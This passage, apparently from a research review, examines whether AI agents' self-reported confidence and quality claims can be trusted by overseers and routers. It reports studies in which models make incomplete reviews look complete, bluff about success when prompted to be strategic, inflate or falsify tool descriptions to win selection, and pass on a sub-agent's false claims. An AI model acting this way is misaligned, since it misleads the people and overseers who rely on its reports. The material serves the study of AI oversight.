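An overseer could also ask an agent to forecast its own success. The forecasts may be badly calibrated, meaning too high or too low on average. They may also fail to discriminate, meaning they are no higher for tasks the agent completes than for tasks it fails. Researchers usually measure discrimination by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect discrimination gives 1.

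*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), from Anthropic, found that large models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. Models trained to predict which questions they could answer did this well, but they were less well calibrated on new kinds of question. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) tested eleven models and found them overconfident on average. They were most overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on the easiest ones, so an overseer can't correct a model's confidence by subtracting the same amount every time.

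Coding tasks are closer to the work overseers delegate. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to forecast their success on 1,140 short programming problems before attempting them. Every model was overconfident, but most did better than chance at predicting which problems they would solve. Newer Claude models did better on both counts, while GPT and Llama models showed no such trend.

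In a second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine contracts in a row, paying $1 for a correct program and charging $1 for a wrong one. They chose the problems so that the model could solve half of them. Overconfidence now cost the model money, and it was told the result of every contract it accepted. All the models still forecast success more than half the time. The models accepted and declined contracts roughly as their forecasts implied, which suggests that the forecasts reflected the expectations behind their choices rather than a show of confidence. Claude Sonnet 3.5 came to decline about half the contracts and began to make a profit, though it got no better at telling which ones it could fulfil. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many as before and made almost no money.

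Models' forecasts of their own success don't reliably improve as they work, either. Barkan and colleagues gave ten models 499 longer software tasks and asked for a new forecast after every step. Only four of the ten distinguished their successes from their failures significantly better after finishing than after the first step, and all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked.

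*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 100 harder tasks that require changes to several files. A second agent running on the same model made the forecasts, and this agent could read the code but not run it. It made one forecast before the work began and another after seeing the finished change.

| Model | Actual success | Forecast before | Forecast after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
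|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |

An overseer who chose the model with the highest forecast would have chosen Gemini, which succeeded least often. This is the same mistake as choosing agent A, the code reviewer that claimed to find 95% of bugs. Even when a model's forecasts distinguish well between the tasks it will complete and those it will fail, they may be useless for comparing it with other models.

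The forecasts each model made before starting work were less accurate than stating its actual success rate for every task. Their Brier scores (the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, so lower is better) were 0.33 for GPT, 0.34 for Claude and 0.77 for Gemini. Stating the actual success rates would have scored about 0.23, 0.20 and 0.17. The forecasts might still help to rank tasks, but the evidence is weak. With only 100 tasks, the 95% interval for Claude's ranking score of 0.64 runs from 0.49 to 0.78, which includes the score expected from guessing.

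Asking the second agent to look for bugs before it gave its final forecast helped somewhat. Claude's average forecast fell from 61% to 47% and its AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.64, although that rise could be due to chance. GPT's forecasts fell by about the same amount for successes and failures, so an overseer who knew GPT's success rate could have made the same correction without the extra review.

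Kaddour and colleagues also had the second agent judge unfinished work. Its average estimate of Claude's chance of success fell to 17% by three-quarters of the way through, but it fell about as much for tasks that succeeded as for those that failed. An overseer that stops work whenever the estimate drops could therefore stop much of the work that would have succeeded. In contrast, the Claude models that Barkan and colleagues asked about their own work grew more confident. The two studies used different models. They also asked different questions, since Kaddour and colleagues told the second agent to look for signs of confusion.

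An agent's forecasts of its own success may mostly reflect how hard a task looks. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on simulated household tasks that it attempted repeatedly. In the first few steps, its forecasts separated easier tasks from harder ones with an AUROC of about 0.83. But its opening forecasts were no better than chance at separating successful from failed attempts at the same task. Over whole attempts, the number of steps taken so far predicted the outcome better than the model's confidence did. If larger models behave similarly, their forecasts could help an overseer sort tasks by difficulty but not decide whether to trust a particular attempt.

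An agent's past record may be a better basis for forecasts than its stated confidence. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) compared stated confidence with estimates based on the agent's earlier attempts. On AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated apps where failed attempts often look successful, stated confidence scored an average of 0.72 across four models, and the estimates from experience scored 0.86. Making those estimates requires knowing which earlier attempts actually succeeded.

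### How false reports spoil a track record

An overseer that takes each agent's word for how its last job went will build its track record out of those reports. If *c* is the share of jobs that the agent truly completes and *m* is the share of the others that it makes look complete, its record will show a completion rate of

$$c + (1 - c)\,m.$$

GPT-5.6-luna opened every file in 22% of its OverclaimBench runs and made 96% of the rest look complete, so 97% of its reviews would appear complete. Claude Opus 5 opened every file in 39% of its runs, but only 75% of its reviews would appear complete because it admitted more of its gaps. That is the lowest apparent completion rate of all twelve models, although Opus 5 actually completed more reviews than most of them. Across the eleven models that attempted all five tasks, the correlation between apparent and actual completion is about −0.2, so an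 overseer can learn almost nothing from apparent completion about which model does more thorough work.

A longer record wouldn't help, because after ten thousand reviews the overseer would know luna's apparent rate very precisely, but it would still be 97%. The record would also hide bad forecasts, since an agent that predicted success 95% of the time would look almost perfectly calibrated. A provider could put such a record on an agent's card in good faith.

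An agent's apparent rate can also rise more when it stops admitting gaps than when it completes more work. If luna completed ten percentage points more of its reviews and misled as often as before in the rest, its apparent rate would rise by only about 0.4 points. If Opus 5 stopped admitting its gaps and did no extra work, its apparent rate would rise by 25 points.

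## Do AI agents inflate their claims when being chosen pays?

The agents in OverclaimBench already had the job, so a false report couldn't win it for them. An agent that earns a fee only when an overseer picks it has a direct reason to overstate its chances of success. But if it also benefits from being picked again, overstating carries a risk, because a confident claim followed by a failure could lose it the next job. Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) analyze this trade-off mathematically in *The Confidence Game*, then put a language model in the agent's role.

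### When a confident claim is worth acting on

In their game, an overseer faces one task in each of two rounds. It can do the task itself, which costs effort *e* and always succeeds, or pay a smaller fee *c* to an agent that may fail. Success is worth *r*. Doing the task yields *r* − *e*, and delegating it to an agent with success probability *p* yields *rp* − *c* on average, so the overseer should delegate when

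$$p > 1 - \frac{e-c}{r}.$$

With *r* = 10, *e* = 4 and *c* = 1, the overseer earns 6 by doing the task itself and 10*p* − 1 by delegating. Delegating is better if the agent's chance of success is above 70%.

The agent knows its exact chance of succeeding at a task. In the paper's experiments, that chance is 85% on an easy task and 15% on a hard one, and the agent can claim either figure. Able agents find 80% of tasks easy, and less able agents find 20% easy. Honest agents always report the true figure, while strategic agents report whichever figure earns them the most in fees. The overseer doesn't know which kind of agent it faces, and it must delegate a task to find out whether the agent can do it.

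Suppose the overseer thinks that an agent is 80% likely to be honest and 50% likely to be able. If strategic agents claim an 85% chance of success on every task, agents that make this claim succeed about 73% of the time, which is just enough for the overseer to delegate. If the overseer thought that fewer than about 73% of agents were honest, it would ignore the claim and do the work itself. Strategic agents therefore benefit from bluffing (claiming 85% on a hard task) only because enough agents are honest to make the claim credible.

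### Why honesty unravels, and what reputation can restrain

Arghal and colleagues prove that there is no equilibrium in which all agents report honestly. If the overseer expected honesty, it would assume that every claim of 85% came from an easy task, and it would blame any failure on bad luck. A strategic agent could then claim 85% on a hard task, collect the fee and fail without looking dishonest. Admitting that the task was hard would hurt its reputation, because able agents have fewer hard tasks. In the example, one such admission would cut the overseer's belief that the agent is able from 50% to 20%.

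In the last round, strategic agents have no reputation left to protect, so they always bluff if the overseer will act on the claim. In the first round, their behaviour depends on whether the overseer would still trust them after a failure:

| Overseer's belief that the agent is honest / able | Expected success after a claim of 85% | The same in round two, if the agent succeeded | The same in round two, if it failed |
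|---|---|---|---|
| 90% / 90% | 83% | 83% | 78% |
| 80% / 50% | 73% | 77% | 54% |

(These figures assume that strategic agents bluff on every hard task.)

An agent with the reputation in the top row would still get work after a failure, so it bluffs on every hard task, however much it cares about the future. The agent in the bottom row would lose the next fee if it failed, and it fails 85% of the time when it bluffs. It still bluffs on every hard task if it gives the current fee more than 46% of the total weight. If it gives the current fee less weight than that, it bluffs on only about 41% of its hard tasks in this example.

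Reputation can't bring this rate down to zero. If patient agents never bluffed, the overseer would go back to blaming failures on bad luck, and bluffing would again go unpunished. Greater patience doesn't lower the rate further, because the rate depends only on the overseer's beliefs. Some agents would lose the overseer's trust even after a success. They bluff on every hard task only if they care more about the current fee than the next one.

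An agent can also gain by claiming too little, since the overseer never sees how an agent it rejected would have done. But a strategic agent that hides its easy tasks gives up fees unless the overseer regards a low claim as at least as good a sign as a high one. The overseer will do so only if strategic agents say "15%" on easy tasks and "85%" on some hard ones, and it thinks fewer than half of agents are honest. The participants in Lyon who understated their ability did so simply because they didn't want the job.

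### A language model in the agent's place

Arghal and colleagues gave the agent's role to gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model from 2025. They instructed it to maximise its weighted fees over the two rounds and told it "You are STRATEGIC and HIGH-ABILITY". They added that a strategic agent's signal need not match its true probability of success. They also told the model its exact chance of success on each task, so it couldn't overstate its chances by mistake.

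The researchers created 100 situations by varying the overseer's beliefs and the weight on the first fee. In each situation, the model made 20 claims about an easy task and 20 about a hard one. A formula, rather than a person or another model, represented the overseer. The model claimed high confidence 98% of the time on easy tasks and 56% of the time on hard ones, which it knew it would probably fail.

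The model still bluffed less than the theory predicts. In the 16 situations where the overseer would trust a high claim and the first fee carried the most weight, a strategic agent should bluff on every hard task, but the model bluffed on 72% of them. The reason seems to be that it was too pessimistic about its payoffs, not that it was reluctant to lie. Before each claim, it estimated the payoff from both options, and when the estimates differed it chose the option with the higher one 95% of the time. But where the overseer was certain to act on a high claim, the model put the chance of that at 68% on average. It also expected less than half of the next fee in situations where it was sure to get all of it. However, the model wrote its estimates and its claim in the same response, so it might have been reluctant to bluff and written pessimistic estimates to match.

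In a second experiment, the model judged its chances on multiple-choice maths questions. It answered each question once when asked plainly and once as a strategic agent in the game, giving 1,088 pairs of answers.

| | Asked plainly | In the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 82.2% | 85.8% |
| Share of answers correct | 72.6% | 66.5% |
| Average confidence when right, minus when wrong | 28.5 points | 13.9 points |
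| Share correct when the model claimed at least 90% | 86.8% | 74.0% |

The gap between confidence and accuracy doubled, from 9.6 to 19.2 points. Arghal and colleagues attribute this to the game's incentives, but almost two-thirds of the increase came from worse answers rather than higher claims, and they couldn't establish why the answers got worse. The last two rows matter more to an overseer because they show that a high claim became a less reliable sign of a correct answer. More than half of the claims in the game were exactly 100%, similar to how claims cluster at the top of the scale in Kartik's model of lying costs.

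The model also claimed at least 60% confidence in the game on 65% of the questions where its plain confidence had been below 60%. Some of that rise could be chance, because a model may give a different figure each time it is asked. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, allowed for this by asking agents to repeat their confidence with nothing at stake. Six agents running on Qwen and DeepSeek models competed to have their web search results used, and a coordinator chose the two with the highest stated confidence. When agents were rewarded for being selected, their stated confidence was 22 points higher than in the neutral repeat, and 96% of the eligible agents crossed the cutoff for selection. When the reward also depended on accuracy, the increase shrank to 7 points, but 52% still crossed the cutoff.

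### What bluffing costs the overseer

Suppose that half of all tasks are easy and every agent is strategic, claiming 85% on all the easy tasks and 56% of the hard ones. With the earlier values of *r*, *e* and *c*, the overseer earns the following on average per task:

| Situation | Overseer's average payoff |
|---|---|
| Agents report honestly | 6.75 |
| The overseer does every task itself | 6.00 |
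| Agents bluff and the overseer believes them | 5.21 |
| Agents bluff and the overseer knows how often | 6.00 |

An overseer that knows the bluffing rate can calculate that a claim of 85% is followed by success only 60% of the time. It therefore does every task itself, which avoids the losses from bad delegation. But it still misses the extra 0.75 it would have gained with honest reports, because it can no longer use the claims to identify the easy tasks.

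Arghal and colleagues made this calculation over both rounds, using the model's measured behaviour and different mixtures of honest and strategic agents. An overseer that took claims at face value lost 68% of what it could have gained by delegating to honest agents. An overseer that knew how often agents bluffed would still have suffered 71% of that loss. This means any overseer would have lost about 48% of the possible gain, and a shrewder one could have recovered only about 20% of it.

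The 68% is probably too high. Two-thirds of the loss comes from the second round, in which the researchers assumed, without testing it, that strategic agents would bluff on every hard task. Even in the first round, the model bluffed only 72% of the time when the theory predicted 100%. The researchers also assumed that less able agents would behave like the "high-ability" one, although the model bluffed about 11 percentage points less often in a smaller test that gave it the low-ability role.

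Believing agents' claims does less damage when more of the agents are able. If all agents are strategic and fewer than 64% of them are able, an overseer that believes their claims is worse off than with no agent. Even if all of them are able, the overseer loses 36% of the possible gain.

### How much depends on the goal in the prompt

The bluffing rate ranged from 56% to 86% across five wordings of the prompt. It was lowest in the version that produced the headline result, which required the model to write out its expected payoffs before making a claim. All five versions gave the model the goal of maximising fees, and none asked for honesty. The experiment therefore shows that a model will bluff when its instructions make it a self-interested player, but it doesn't measure how often a model would bluff by default. A provider could easily write such instructions, and the overseer would never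 see them.

Models sometimes mislead without explicit permission. In a simulated contest over resources, *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) compared what language-model agents said they would do next with what they did. The two differed in 44% of cases without permission to lie and in 65% with it. The paper counts every mismatch as a lie, even if the agent had changed its mind.

In *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) ran a test that is closer to how agents advertise. They took ten real data tools for Amazon and ten for Instagram from a public online store, and gave each tool a seller agent that could rewrite its description. The instructions told each seller to aim to be selected more often in the next round, but allowed it to leave the description unchanged. The instructions did not mention exaggeration or honesty.

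For each platform, the researchers wrote 360 questions, each asking for one piece of information about one product or account. They first ran every tool on every product or account to learn which tools could answer each question. A buyer agent then chose a tool for each question using only the tools' descriptions. Sellers saw a real sample of their own tool's output, all ten current descriptions and the number of times buyers had just chosen each tool. The sellers rewrote their descriptions before each of 19 further rounds.

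A claim counts as unsupported if the promised field, such as a product's price, doesn't appear in the seller's own sample. The table shows the average number of unsupported claims per description and the share of questions for which the buyer picked a tool that could answer. Ranges cover the two buyer agents, which ran on Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Who wrote the descriptions | Unsupported claims, Amazon | Buyers' success, Amazon | Unsupported claims, Instagram | Buyers' success, Instagram |
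|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original vendors | 0.5 | 87–89% | 0.0 | 74–80% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.5 | 91–92% | 0.3 | 78–92% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.5–0.7 | 83–93% | 0.1 | 89–92% |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.6–0.7 | 89–94% | 0.2–0.4 | 90–93% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.6 | 87–90% | 0.3–0.5 | 75% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 4.1–4.9 | 29–31% | 3.4–4.0 | 40% |

Sellers on all five models came to claim more fields than the vendors had, including some that their tools rarely returned. Tang and colleagues call this "toolflation". It was mild with four of the models, and in 11 of those four models' 16 markets, buyers did better than with the vendors' own descriptions because lists of specific fields helped them pick out the capable tools. But the best tool often lost business. On Amazon, its share of the choices fell from 63% to 21% when DeepSeek wrote the descriptions, and most of the lost choices went to other capable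 tools.

The Gemini sellers copied one another until buyers could hardly tell the tools apart. In 61–79% of cases, buyers then chose the first tool in the list. The list order was random, so the buyers' success rate on Amazon fell almost to the 28% expected from choosing at random.

One of the Amazon tools was a database of sellers' contact details that couldn't answer any of the 360 questions. Its Gemini seller began to describe it as a product scraper (a tool that collects product data), and one buyer then chose it up to 53 times in a round. Twice the seller described it accurately again, and each time the buyer stopped choosing it until the seller resumed the false description. With the other four models, the same tool ended the run with an accurate description and no selections from that buyer.

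Cheap-talk theory predicts that all five models would make the claims useless. Tang and colleagues conclude that only the sellers' own restraint protected buyers in the mild markets. But the sellers had no memory of earlier rounds, so some may have failed to discover that inflated claims won more work. A real provider could test many descriptions and keep the ones that won the most work. Each model also ran in its maker's own agent software, which may explain part of the difference between the models.

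Changing the sellers' goal had very different effects on the two models that the researchers retested. These figures are for Amazon after several rounds, with Claude Opus 5 as the buyer:

| Seller's goal | Gemini: unsupported claims | Gemini: buyers' success | GPT-5.6 Sol: unsupported claims | GPT-5.6 Sol: buyers' success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be selected more often | 3.9 | 41% | 0.5 | 92% |
| The same, but describe only what the tool returns | 0.8 | 94% | 0.6 | 93% |
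| Revenue depends entirely on being selected | 5.4 | 30% | 0.5 | 92% |

A single sentence made the Gemini sellers about as accurate as the others, while the GPT sellers hardly reacted to either change. An overseer therefore can't predict how much an agent will inflate its claims from the prompt alone, because it also depends on the model.

Requests for honesty can also fail. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models write listings for a simulated online marketplace. Even when instructed to be honest, models under pressure to beat their rivals invented 63% to 80% of the product features they added. Tang and colleagues' sellers faced milder pressure, received a more specific request, and ran on newer models than the four that Yang and colleagues tested, which included GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

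### Do language models protect their reputations?

The sellers in *Toolflation* had no reputation to lose, because buyers didn't see their names or past results. Yang and colleagues added a star rating that fell when false claims drew complaints, and lower ratings reduced sales. In the theory of the Confidence Game, such a threat restrains at least some agents. But losing sales barely changed how often the models invented features, even though they could see their ratings.

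A short note shown after their rating had fallen did change the models' behaviour. It reminded them to watch their reputation and sales and to reconsider anything that might have reduced either. When the note stayed in the models' memory, the share of invented features fell by about 60 percentage points for the two models that had lied most, and by 17 and 34 points for the other two. Otherwise, the models started inventing features again as soon as their ratings recovered. Explaining in the prompt that false claims would reduce their sales left the rate at about 50%.

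Yang and colleagues interpret this as self-interested honesty, since a neutral note given at the same moments had no effect. But when the original note appeared in every round, models became honest even if lying didn't affect their ratings. They may therefore be responding more to the note's wording, as they would to an instruction, than to the prospect of losing sales.

The model in the Confidence Game did take future payoffs into account, bluffing about 12 to 16 percentage points more often when the current fee mattered most. But Arghal and colleagues had explained the payoffs and asked it to calculate them, so an overseer shouldn't assume that an agent will protect its reputation just because doing so would be profitable. The provider might protect the agent's reputation instead, by rewriting its instructions after losing customers.

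### Can honesty training replace an aversion to lying?

Many people pass up money rather than lie, as some of the applicants in Adelaide did. Developers try to train a similar restraint into AI models. The four mild models in *Toolflation* behaved as if they had it, staying close to their evidence when exaggerating would have won them more work. But none of these experiments compares a model with and without honesty training, so they can't show that training caused this restraint.

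If it was, someone else can still switch off the result more easily than they could a person's reluctance to lie. A person who dislikes lying usually still dislikes it when an employer asks for a lie, whereas some models, such as Mythos 5.1, may lie if the provider's instructions tell them to. Competition also makes people less honest, as the experiments with rival senders showed. The GPT-5.6 Sol sellers stayed accurate when told that their revenue depended on being selected, but that test lasted only ten rounds.

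People also differ, so a group of applicants will usually include some who tell the truth. Agents that run on the same model may all exaggerate, as the Gemini sellers did. An overseer could then adjust claims for each model's tendency to exaggerate, as it might for each provider's. But an A2A agent card has no field for the underlying model, and the provider's instructions may have changed how the model behaves.

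Every market in *Toolflation* used a single seller model, so the study didn't test how sellers that exaggerate less fare against those that exaggerate more. In Kartik's model, an honest newcomer among agents that exaggerate looks worse than it is. The contact database won work only when its seller misdescribed it. If sellers that exaggerate less lose work in mixed markets, providers will have a reason to pick models that exaggerate more, and honesty training will protect overseers only from agents whose providers choose to keep it.

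## What happens when work is assigned by self-reported quality?

Routing means assigning tasks to agents automatically by a rule. One simple rule gives each task to the agent that claims the highest quality. This favours agents that perform well, but also agents that exaggerate. Whether it beats picking at random depends on which agents exaggerate most.

### When the highest claim is worse than a random pick

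Write an agent's claim as *m* = *q* + *b*, where *q* is its true quality and *b* is its own inflation. The best straight-line prediction of quality from the claim has the slope

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(q,m)}{\mathrm{Var}(m)} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(q)+\mathrm{Cov}(q,b)}{\mathrm{Var}(m)}.$$

The variance, Var, measures how much agents differ. The covariance, Cov, is negative when one quantity tends to fall as the other rises. Since Var(*m*) is positive, higher claims predict lower quality when

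$$\mathrm{Cov}(q,b) < -\mathrm{Var}(q).$$

This means that, on average, an agent that is one point worse inflates its self-reported quality by more than one extra point, so weak agents report higher quality than strong ones.

The three code-review agents meet this condition. They actually find 60%, 85% and 78% of bugs and overstate those rates by 35, 3 and 2 points, so Var(*q*) is about 111 and Cov(*q*, *b*) is about −154. On average, each point of lost quality comes with about 1.4 points of extra inflation. The worst of the three agents makes the highest claim.

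If exaggeration is unrelated to quality, the covariance is zero and claims still help. Suppose ten agents apply, and their quality and inflation are both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest claim will be about 22 points above the average claim, with half of the difference coming from quality and half from inflation. The overseer therefore gets an agent about 11 points better than a random one. But even if the overseer subtracts the average inflation from the claim, it will still overestimate that agent's quality by about 11 points.

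If every agent claims 100%, inflation is 100 − *q* and its covariance with *q* is exactly −Var(*q*). The claims carry no information, as in the cheap-talk equilibrium, so choosing by claim is the same as choosing at random. Choosing the highest claim does worse than random only if some strong agents claim less than weak ones, for example because they are honest. The overseer must also keep rewarding high claims. If it knew that the weaker agents among A, B and C claimed more, it could hire C, which claims the least and finds 78%, but agents would soon learn to understate their performance.

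The people in Zhang and Bayer's experiment were far from this threshold. Weaker applicants exaggerated more, but claims still rose by nearly 0.9 sums for each additional sum an applicant solved. Two sets of results for AI models from earlier sections look worse: the forecasts of success that Kaddour and colleagues collected before three models did coding work, and the OverclaimBench reviews that appeared complete, for the eleven models that attempted every task.

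| Claims | Change in the claim per extra point of true performance | Average true performance | True performance behind the highest claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code-review agents (hypothetical) | −0.4 | 74% | 60% |
| Forecasts by three coding models | −2.0 | 28% | 22% |
| Apparently complete reviews, eleven models | −0.1 | 33% | 22% and 41% (a tie) |

The result for forecasts depends heavily on Gemini 3 Pro, whose predicted success rate was 99%. Of the other two models, the better one had the higher forecast. For the reviews, picking the model with the highest apparent rate is about as good as picking at random. None of these models was competing for work, so claims can be this misleading even without that incentive.

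The condition describes the average trend, which can fail to hold for the highest claims. Suppose nine honest agents find 50%, 55%, 60% and so on up to 90% of the bugs, and a tenth finds 40% but claims 95%. Across all ten, each extra point claimed goes with about 0.4 extra points of quality. But the agent with the highest claim is the worst, finding 40% of the bugs when the average agent finds 67%. The overseer would have done best to hire the second-highest claimant. A single agent can therefore make the highest claimant a bad choice even when claims are informative overall, and a longer list of applicants is more likely to include such an agent.

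### The Provenance Paradox

Prakash (2026), in *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing*, simulated this problem with ten agents whose true quality lay between 0.45 and 0.95. Seven reported their quality to within 0.02. The other three added 0.35 to 0.45, which put their claims above everyone else's. The quality of each result was the agent's true quality plus a little random noise. Prakash ran 100 tasks under each of three routing rules:

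| Rule | Average quality of results | Tasks given to inflating agents | Tasks given to the best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.68 | 25% | 6% |
| Highest claim | 0.55 | 100% | 0% |
| Highest true quality | 0.95 | 0% | 100% |

The "paradox" is that information about agents' quality made the results worse than no information. (The paper's conclusion gives this difference an effect size of 9.51, but its table of results gives −0.98. The larger figure roughly matches the gap between the bottom two rows.)

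Prakash then tried 36 versions of the simulation, varying the number of agents, the share that inflated their claims and the amount of inflation. Following the claims was worse than choosing at random in ten versions, mostly those where at least 30% of agents inflated by a medium or large amount. It never worked as well as following true quality. The abstract says that the paradox "emerges reliably" when dishonest agents are present. This is too strong, because the design called for inflating agents in all 36 versions and 26 of them didn't produce it. The body of the paper more carefully describes the effect as real but not universal.

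The simulation can't show how often real agents would create this problem, because Prakash scripted the inflated claims. In the main version, the big exaggerations came from low-quality agents. If the three best agents had exaggerated instead, the same routing rule would have picked good agents. The paper calls the third rule "attested", which suggests that a third party vouched for each agent's quality, but the rule used the true values. Its score of 0.95 is an upper limit on what an overseer could achieve by checking, because it assumes perfect, free and up-to-date measurements of every agent.

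Prakash also ran a small test with real models. The agents were Claude Sonnet, the smaller Claude Haiku, and a version of Haiku limited to one or two sentences per answer. The limited version claimed a quality of 0.95, while the others claimed 0.85 and 0.80. Sonnet graded the answers to ten reasoning tasks on a scale from 1 to 10. The average grade was 8.90 when tasks went to the agent with the highest claim, 9.30 when they were assigned at random, and 9.30 when Sonnet did them all.

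The evidence for Prakash's claim that this confirms the paradox is weak. The gap of 0.4 is four points in total over ten tasks, and the paper reports no test of whether it could be chance. The grader was also one of the candidates. Always choosing the supposedly best agent did no better than choosing at random. If the random rule had used all three agents equally, ordinary Haiku would have had to average about 9.7 to produce these figures, which would make it better than Sonnet. Either chance strongly affected the results or the assumed ranking of the agents was wrong.

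As a remedy, Prakash proposes a label for every quality figure that an agent publishes. The labels extend the LLM Delegate Protocol, Prakash's own format for describing agents:

- "Self-claimed" means that the figure comes from the agent alone.
- "Runtime-observed" means that the system running the agents measured it on recent jobs.
- "Issuer-attested" means that a named third party verified it.
- "Externally benchmarked" means that an outside service measured it on standard tests.

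Each figure applies to one skill and can go out of date when the model changes. A router could then give self-reported figures less weight or ignore them.

The experiments didn't test these labels, and Prakash acknowledges that there is not yet a way to sign an attestation or establish who issued it. Without one, an agent could label its own figure "issuer-attested", and the label itself would be unverified. A "runtime-observed" figure can also be wrong, because if the system counts a job as successful whenever the agent reports success, the figure will include the agent's false reports.

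### How AI overseers read descriptions

Prakash's router compares numbers, but agent cards and tool listings have no field for reliability. An AI overseer choosing from them usually has to read the provider's own description, so its choice also depends on how it responds to wording.

In *Advertising to Agents*, Wang (2026) gave two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini, a request and a choice of two tools. In the basic comparison, the tools did the same thing and only one description contained praise, such as "A world-class weather forecast tool". One superlative raised the praised tool's share of choices by 31 percentage points for nano and 39 for mini. A checkable detail, such as the forecast's resolution, had about the same effect (28 and 40 points). Four kinds of praise together raised the share by about 43 points for both models, and by 31 to 35 points in areas Wang had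 set aside for a final test.

When two tools are equally good, preferring the praised one does no harm. Wang therefore also praised tools that couldn't do the job. If the tool covered the wrong region or language, neither model ever picked it. Praise did mislead them when the tool's limit was a number too small for the task, as these results for nano show:

| Task | Limit of the unsuitable tool | Picked it without praise | Picked it with praise |
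|---|---|---|---|
| Handle a 300 MB file | 5 MB | 50% | 80% |
| Find 15 sources | 5 results | 8% | 68% |
| Run code for 5 minutes | 10 seconds | 8% | 50% |
| Invite 40 people | 5 people | 5% | 35% |
| Email 120 people | 3 people | 0% | 20% |

Mini did much better, making such a mistake only in the search for sources, where it picked the unsuitable tool 43% of the time when praise was present. Wang decided after seeing the data to separate the numerical limits from the others. All the results are also provisional, because independent raters hadn't yet confirmed that the praise contained no checkable claims.

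The models did better when the limits were in separate fields instead of in a sentence. For the four tasks in Wang's main set that had a numerical limit, fields without sales text raised nano's correct choices from 49% to 88%. But nano also chose correctly 84% of the time from ordinary sentences without praise. Nano could therefore compare the numbers, and the fields helped mainly by weakening the effect of praise. The fields would be just as persuasive if the provider filled them in falsely.

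Warning the overseer was less effective. In an earlier, exploratory study, Wang told five models in their instructions that some tools were commercial partners. Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 became noticeably less likely to pick the tool with the sales pitch. A "Sponsored" label had a larger effect, lowering that tool's share by 26 to 34 percentage points for four of the five models.

An unverified link to a well-known name can also sway a model's choice of tool. Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, gave models pairs of identical tools and added a sentence to one description that linked the tool to a famous company or person. GPT-4.1 used that tool 9% to 44% more than the other, while Qwen2.5-7B hardly reacted. The reasoning model o4-mini used a tool described as trusted by OpenAI in 76% of cases, and the plain version in 9%. When a description combined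 several kinds of claim, both GPT-4.1 and Qwen used that tool more than eleven times as much as the other. These models date from 2024 and 2025, but the sellers in *Toolflation* also won work from newer models by embellishing their descriptions.

Providers have a strong reason to praise their own tools. Wang calculates that with two tools and an overseer like nano, adding praise is worthwhile unless it costs more than 92% of the value of the traffic that an equal split would bring. If both providers add it, the traffic is split equally again and neither gains anything for the money spent. In cheap-talk theory, an overseer can then only choose at random, but an AI overseer's choice may depend on the order in which the tools are listed.

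When tools had identical descriptions, both models in Wang's study picked the first one about 86% of the time. Faghih and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 used the first of two identical tools in 80% of cases and the second in 14%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, by contrast, picked the first only 21% of the time. These habits do no harm if the list is shuffled, because always choosing the first agent is then a random choice. But a provider that can influence the order can win most of the work for its agent, even if the agent is no better than the others and doesn't claim to be.

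In a more realistic setting, the order of the list mattered less than the order in which agents replied. In *Magentic Marketplace*, a Microsoft study, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) simulated a market where AI assistants bought meals or building services for customers from businesses' agents. The assistants could search, ask questions, receive offers and pay. Stronger models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose about equally often from each position in the search results. But all the models usually took the first offer they received, at rates of 60% to 100%. Bansal and colleagues estimate that replying first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage.

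Longer lists of businesses led to worse purchases. When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, the total benefit to customers fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (on its lowest reasoning setting) and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they saw. The researchers suspect that longer lists led assistants to contact more unsuitable businesses and then accept an early, poor offer, but they didn't test this explanation. When several offers are equally good, taking the first one saves time without leaving the customer worse off.

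When the search returned the three best matches for each request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result by asking about prices and services. The researchers had not added false descriptions to these runs, so what agents say about themselves can be very useful when it is true. In separate runs with manipulation, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, while some weaker models sent all their payments to the manipulator.

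### What an AI overseer passes on

An AI overseer often reports to a person, who may never see the sub-agents' messages. If the overseer repeats their claims without checking them, those claims reach the person as the overseer's own.

*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens with false statements about a document's content. The researchers asked agents to summarise three documents, mostly research papers and novels, with the help of a sub-agent that returned a five-sentence summary of each. They had replaced one main claim in each summary with a false one. For instance, a summary of the paper that introduced the Transformer, the design behind most language models, stated that the Transformer relied on convolution instead of attention.

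Across 14 models, agents repeated the false claim in 40% of cases on average (range 23% to 61%). Even when a model could give the correct information without the sub-agent, it repeated the false claim 27% of the time (95% interval 15% to 41%). In another task, where agents answered questions about a long text using a sub-agent's report, they adopted the false claim in 95% of cases.

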